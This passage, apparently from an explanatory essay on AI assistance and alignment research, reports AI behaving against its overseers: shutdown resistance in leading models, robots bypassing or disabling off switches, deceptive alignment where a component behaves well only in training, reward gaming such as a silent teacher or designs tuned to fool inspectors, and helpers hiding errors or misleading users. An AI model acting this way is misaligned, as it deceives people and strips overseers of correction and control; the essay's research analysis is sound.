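The system asked clarifying questions more often when a question was ambiguous than when it was clear, so it had learned more than a general habit of asking. But it also asked an unnecessary question in more than a quarter of the clear cases.

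Later work has varied the method. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the assistant can also give several answers that cover different meanings of the request. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes UserRL, which trains assistants on conversations with simulated users about tasks such as planning a trip or solving a puzzle.

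### When a question is worth asking

A designer can also calculate the value of a question directly. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this with a method called REVOIR, which needs no extra training. At each turn it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might want, and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
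2. It proposes some questions and imagines how a user with each of those aims would answer.
3. For each imagined answer, it updates the scores and estimates how good its best reply would then be.
4. It asks the best question if the expected improvement is worth the effort of reading and answering it. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose a correct reply scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking the user a question subtracts c for the inconvenience. If the most likely meaning has probability p, acting at once scores p on average, while asking first scores 1 − c. The assistant should therefore ask only if c is less than 1 − p. That threshold is 0.5 when two meanings are equally likely and 0.1 when the assistant is already 90% sure of one.

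The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong reply. Suppose a correction also costs c. The assistant can simply act, and the user has to correct it only when it is wrong, so acting first earns

1 − (1 − p) × c.

This is better than 1 − c for any p above zero. Asking first makes sense only if a mistake is harder to fix than a question is to answer, as when an assistant might delete the wrong files. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct answers, REVOIR made use of this and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods they compared.

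They tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated home, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it met 56% of the preferences of unfamiliar users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions that would help it imitate an assistant who already knew the preferences met about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a method that asked a question at every opportunity. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched that method, though it asked far fewer questions.

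Another comparison supports Shah's point about irrelevant questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried a version that chose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty about the user's aims, whether or not this would improve the reply. On ambiguous factual questions, its answers were about as good as REVOIR's, but it asked the user more questions.

Ordinary language models don't seem to make this calculation unprompted. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to reason for longer, it asked for clarification less often, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.

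Finding out what someone wants by asking isn't easy for people either. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people took the assistant's role with a simulated shopper who had a particular product in mind. After up to 15 turns of conversation, they ranked 15 products and put the right one first 48% of the time, compared with about 7% expected from guessing.

### How far simulated users differ from people

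Most of these results, and some of Ellis and colleagues' evidence for empowerment training, come from experiments in which language models played the user. An assistant could learn to work well with these simulated users and still be unhelpful to people, just as self-play agents in Overcooked learned to work well with copies of themselves but less well with people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people playing customers with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The people were often brief and sometimes annoyed. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% for GPT-4o in the customer's role, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at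 once, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return.

These habits make the assistant's job easier. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real people but on up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 scale of similarity to people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Generally more capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically.

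Zhou and colleagues also found that the test's automatic check of whether customers got what they wanted often disagreed with the customers themselves. In the conversations with people, customers judged 71% of those the check marked as failures to be successful. They judged a third of those it marked as successes to be only partly successful or unsuccessful. An assistant trained on this check would therefore learn from a poor measure of whether it had helped, even if every simulated customer behaved exactly like a person.

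The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate on the retail part of the same test varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. It also compared the simulators with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that they were least accurate when standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

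In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unrealistic user simulator produces a worse assistant. They trained copies of one small model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. The other was the same model after fine-tuning on messages that people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time.

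In a separate test on tasks from real conversations, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest for creative writing and other open-ended work. It had no significant advantage in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on understanding the user. Using a larger model helped with the fine-tuned simulator but not with the role-playing one.

A role-playing simulator can still be useful, since CollabLLM used one and its assistant did better with real people. That study used longer conversations about writing a document and started from a larger model. But the findings of Suh and colleagues show that a designer can't count on the gain. Fine-tuning the simulator on real messages doesn't fully solve the problem either. Four simulators trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the scale that Zhou and colleagues used, below most of the general-purpose models they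 highlight. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty following the detailed instructions for each customer.

The Minecraft results are similar. The behaviour clone predicted people's next actions well but couldn't build a house at a normal pace until Laidlaw and colleagues added planning. In both cases, imitation was most useful for making a realistic partner for the helper to train with, but imitation alone didn't keep that partner pursuing a goal as a person would.

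### Does training produce a helper?

Shah thinks well of assistance games but has said he doesn't work on them because he doubts they would solve the problem if very capable AI comes from scaling up deep learning. Training a neural network is in effect a search for a program that scores well, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. Assistance has its benefits only if that program keeps track of what the person might want and learns from what they do. But training only constrains the program's behavior on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason like a helper.

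Suppose an assistant learns to book flights from conversations in which users leave out only the date. It could learn a program that considers what the user might mean and asks a question when the answer would change the booking. It could also learn one that asks for a date whenever the message doesn't contain one. Both programs would earn the same reward in training. Then someone writes on a Thursday that they want to fly "next Friday". The first program asks whether they mean tomorrow or a week from tomorrow. The second finds a date in the message and books a flight without asking.

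Suh and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators did well with those simulators but much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, so what they learned was partly specific to the simulators they trained with. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-playing simulators it hadn't trained with. More realistic training therefore makes good behaviour more likely to carry over to new users, but it doesn't show how the model produces that behaviour.

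Shah would be more enthusiastic if capable AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search, where designers could write the helper's reasoning into the program. AssistanceZero uses such a search, but after training its network worked just as well without it. The helper is then a learned program like any other. It helped with houses it had never seen, which is good evidence that it would help with similar houses but much weaker evidence that it would help with other tasks.

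REVOIR keeps more of the reasoning explicit, because its designers wrote the rule that compares asking with acting, and the rule applies to every request. But a language model still supplies the possible aims, the imagined answers and the estimates of how good each reply would be. If the possible aims don't include what the user actually wants, REVOIR will compare the wrong options even though it applies the rule correctly.

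## Is it safer to copy a person or to model one?

The mistakes discussed so far have been small, such as a few extra clicks or a lost bowl of soup. AI safety researchers worry about much larger mistakes, made by systems more capable than the people they learn from. Some think the safest such system would copy people, because no person has ever taken over the world. Others prefer a helper that models a person and stays unsure what they want, because that uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction.

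### A copy that never plots

Christiano calls a program that imitates its user a *copycat*. Its main attraction, he writes in the Arbital essay, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't carry out an elaborate scheme unless its user would, so nobody has to list forbidden schemes in advance.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the worst case, in which an AI gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows its extinction. No person has ever had such control, and very few people who had it would accept extinction, so a program that did both would be easy to tell from a person. Training makes a copier harder to tell from a person, so better training should make this outcome less likely. Cohen and Hutter contrast copiers with reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods, which designers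 train to be as competent as possible rather than human-like.

The historical half of the argument is weaker than it looks. Nobody has ever been able to take total control, so we can't learn from history who would do it if they could. A copy might also end up in a position no person has been in, for example if a company ran a million copies at once. The claim that few people would accept extinction doesn't have this problem.

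Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which describe how part of a copying program might come to pursue its own goals. One objection, from Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), is that people plan, so a good copier will probably learn something like a planning process but is unlikely to learn exactly the right one. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and the copier learns to plan without that limit.

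If every task in the recordings takes at most ten steps, a planner that looks ten steps ahead and one that looks ahead without limit could choose the same action every time. The unlimited planner may be simpler to describe. The two would act differently only on a task lasting years, where the unlimited planner might start by acquiring money and influence.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a copier has to fit all its data, not just the tasks on which people happened to plan well. They argue that human planning is usually a bit lazy, and that a program clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell it from perfect planning. A commenter on Krueger's post similarly argued that a fairly simple test could show that the person wouldn't seize the laboratory by force. Krueger answered that he didn't expect anyone to make indistinguishable copies in time, and was worried about the ones people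 would actually build. He also accepts that small mistakes in copying may be harmless, and is unsure how much the problem matters.

Another objection is that a program that continues human text might mistake its own recent output for the opening of a story about an AI that conquers the world, and continue the story, as in a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen. Cohen and Hutter reply that the program would be imitating a human author, who can describe a character who knows how to conquer the world but doesn't know how to do it. That seems right about conquest, but it is less reassuring about smaller harms, because any author knows how a character might lie to its owner.

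Cohen and Hutter spend longest on *deceptive alignment*, an idea they adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Training adjusts a program's internal numbers, or parameters, after each prediction. Suppose part of the program has developed its own goal and understands how training works. It could imitate people well during training to keep its parameters as they are, and no recording would expose it. Once the program is in use, that part could pursue its own goal.

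Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, the scheming part would have to believe that it is running on a computer on Earth and that its choices now affect what it can do later, and predicting people's actions requires neither belief. Second, some other part of the program has to calculate what a person would do, while the scheming part only approves the answer every time. Since that approval adds nothing useful, training should gradually put those parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this conclusive, because it depends on how designers build the program.

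This objection also applies to a trained helper, which could contain a part that behaves well only during training. This is close to Shah's doubt about whether training produces a real helper.

### Copies that are nearly right

Christiano himself thinks the copycat is seriously flawed. Most machines can't match a person exactly in any complicated setting, and how an inexact copy behaves depends on how it approximates the person. The robot with the blocks, for example, copied a person best by always knocking them over.

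Language models are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move the model by penalising the new model's KL divergence from the original imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this limit may be weaker than it looks.

If the imitator gives some behaviour a probability of p, a policy that always does it has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the imitator. A limit of 10 therefore allows any behaviour with a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The limit would rule out inhuman behaviour if the imitator gave it a probability of zero, but a sensible imitator can't do that. In an unfamiliar situation it can't predict exactly what people would do, so it gives some probability to things they would never do, especially simple ones. Reinforcement learning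 can then select for those behaviours.

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open language model. The model played a teacher talking to a student, and a program rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited how far the trained teacher could diverge from the original model over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, because after a few silences the original model was also likely to stay silent. With a limit of 10, the teacher stayed silent less consistently. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the original teacher above the trained one in 85% of comparisons at the smaller limit and 89% at the larger.

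The experiment shows that a model can stay close to an imitator by this measure and still behave unlike any teacher in its data, though a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues also consider an idealised imitator with unlimited computing power. They prove that after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while diverging little from the imitator, however much human data the imitator has seen. More data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly.

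The proposed remedy starts from a more cautious imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives waiting 70% and acting 30%, and another gives them 90% and 10%, the imitator waits with probability 70%, acts with probability 10% and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and no budget allows that action. As with the learners that delegate to a mentor, somebody has to be available to answer, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

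Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore applies to a present-day language model only after pre-training and before rewards have given it a reason to differ from people. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that even at that stage, a model trained to imitate people may have picked up human drives such as self-preservation, which later reinforcement learning can amplify. They propose training a system only to make honest predictions, including predictions about people, with no stake in their consequences. Separate code that people can inspect would handle any action.

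### A reason to leave the off switch alone

A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows how the robot's uncertainty about its goal can remove this reason.

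In the off-switch game, a robot considers an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is to throw out the papers on someone's desk. The robot thinks there is an 80% chance that they are rubbish, which makes clearing them worth 5, and a 20% chance that the person needs them, which makes it worth −10. Acting at once is worth

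0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2

on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the action only when the papers are rubbish, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. With a fully informed and rational person, waiting is never worse than acting or shutting down, and it is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad.

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e. Waiting is then worth

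4 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 4 − 6e,

so the robot should wait only if e is below one third. If it becomes 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, the threshold falls to about 2%. A confident robot will tolerate very little human error. Sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

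σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply this probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person's answers closely follow what the action is worth to them. The second is what the robot would lose if interruptions came at random, like lightning.

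The policy model therefore has to make the person's use of the off switch depend on what they want. If the robot assumes that people allow 80% of proposals regardless of value, waiting for permission to clear the desk is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is less than the 2 it expects from clearing the desk immediately, so it doesn't ask. Fern and colleagues' policy, π(a | s, g), can represent this dependence if someone is more likely to press the switch under some goals than others.

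Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible. In the game, the person's answer is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

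### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The person in the off-switch game knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, relax this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and a robot has code for doing it. The person knows which version of the operating system is running but not which kind of code the robot has, and the robot knows only the kind of code. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

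| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. The person refuses on version 1.0, where agreeing would be worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would be worth 2. Together they earn an average of 1.

They do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that a request means modern code, and refuses it on version 1.0. The average rises to

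(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75,

which is the best possible in this game. A robot that shares all the person's goals, working with someone who never makes a mistake, therefore bypasses them half the time.

If the robot could say which kind of code it had, the person could safely make every decision and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that telling the person more, or letting the robot send only limited messages, can make the best robot defer less often. They also prove that a robot that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. This result is awkward for anyone relying on the robot's uncertainty for safety, because a helper's job includes reducing that uncertainty.

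### Choosing what the person sees

A policy model predicts how someone will respond to what they see, so a helper can also use it to get a particular response. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) prove that even a helper with exactly the person's goals must sometimes withhold information to serve them best. They say a helper *interferes* with an observation when it takes an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects would have given.

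In one example, a person lists the available versions of a software package and picks one to install. The helper can see which versions are compatible with the person's other software but can't send a message. Suppose two of ten versions are compatible. Someone choosing at random from the full list succeeds 20% of the time, but if the helper hides the eight incompatible ones, they always succeed. A person who knows about the filtering learns more from the short list than from the full one, which is partly why Emmons and colleagues avoid calling it deception. The helper wouldn't need to hide anything if it could say which versions work.

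Human error creates another incentive, even if neither side has private information. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The helper can show them the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. If the person follows the near-rational rule with K set to 1, the results are:

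| What the person reads | Chance of choosing correctly | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, overall | 87% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |

The person who reads the summary values the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7, and rarely chooses the wrong one. The helper should therefore show the summary, but only if the person is fairly reliable, with K above about 0.77. A less reliable person gains more from learning when the stakes are high.

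Another of the examples is more troubling than the summary, which few people would object to. Someone is choosing between two computers, both designed for ordinary processing. To learn whether they generally prefer machines built for graphics processors, the helper makes one of the two look like such a machine and sees which they pick. This helps it choose better for them later, but it misleads them about what they are choosing between. The helper has no incentive to do this if the person can tell it their preferences, although Emmons and colleagues note that asking before every decision would be tiresome.

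The same theory gives a helper reason to reveal bad news. Suppose an installation works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without an error log, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so they don't run it. With a log, they run it only when the installation worked, and gain 0.5 on average. A helper that shares their goal therefore turns the log on, but one trained to win approval may win more of it by hiding the error.

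This interference benefits the person because the helper has the right goal. A helper with a slightly wrong goal could influence people in the same ways, and they might not be able to tell which kind of helper they had.

### Preferences a helper can change

The standard assistance game also assumes that what the person wants doesn't change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he rates the first exposure at −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views.

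Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to Bob at first and the system has ten turns. By what Bob wants at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories every time is worth

−100 + 9 × 100 = 800,

so a system that maximises this total will convert him. By his original preferences, the same ten turns are worth −1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come close to maximising the first total, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

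Using only a person's original preferences protects Bob, but it can trap other people in beliefs they already hold. If Bob had believed the theories when he started, the system would keep showing them to him. A therapy chatbot that did the same could keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that its user would otherwise have come to question.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the system should maximise. Each either rewards some influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. The researchers are still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

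Copying removes the reward for converting Bob, but a program that learns from people will also learn how they persuade each other, so it could still convert him.

### Leaving people out of the model

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, suggest avoiding both approaches where possible. They use *human models* to mean any system that learns to represent people's preferences or behaviour, so their argument applies to copying as well as assistance.

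Their main concern is checking the system's work. Suppose an AI designs a city's public transport, and 10% of the designs it considers are good. Human inspectors approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, so half of the approved designs are good. If the AI has also learned what inspectors like, its bad designs might pass 80% of the time. Only 11% of approved designs would then be good, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

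Bugs are also more dangerous in a system that knows what people value. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a system built to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but one built to satisfy people will try to make people worse off. A good model of people's reactions would also help a faulty system hide what it was doing.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that doing without human models is hard. Somebody has to turn a vague goal, such as better transport, into a precise task, and even a precise task contains clues about the people who set it. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Language models are trained on human text, so avoiding human models now seems most practical for specialised systems, such as one that only proves theorems.

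### What evidence would count

Anyone who relies on copying has to assume that the copy stays close to human behaviour in situations nobody recorded, and that later training doesn't reward it for moving away. If a purely imitative system in an unfamiliar situation followed a long plan to gain resources or avoid shutdown, and the people it learned from would not have, that would be strong evidence against the first assumption. Tests on current language models can't settle the matter, because most have been through reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which some leading models resisted shutdown while they had unfinished tasks. The resistance could come from copying human self-preservation, from the rewards in reinforcement learning, or from both. Running the same test on each model before its reinforcement learning would help to separate these explanations.

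Relying on modelling means assuming that the person knows something useful that the helper doesn't and can act on it, and that the helper's model isn't so misspecified that it becomes confident of the wrong goal. If helpers overrode people more often as they gathered data, but weren't right more often when they did, their confidence would be misplaced and the argument from uncertainty would fail in practice. The assumption that helpers don't benefit from changing people's preferences needs a separate test. Before people start using a helper, researchers could ask them which changes in themselves they would object to, then check whether those changes are more common among users than among similar people without a helper.
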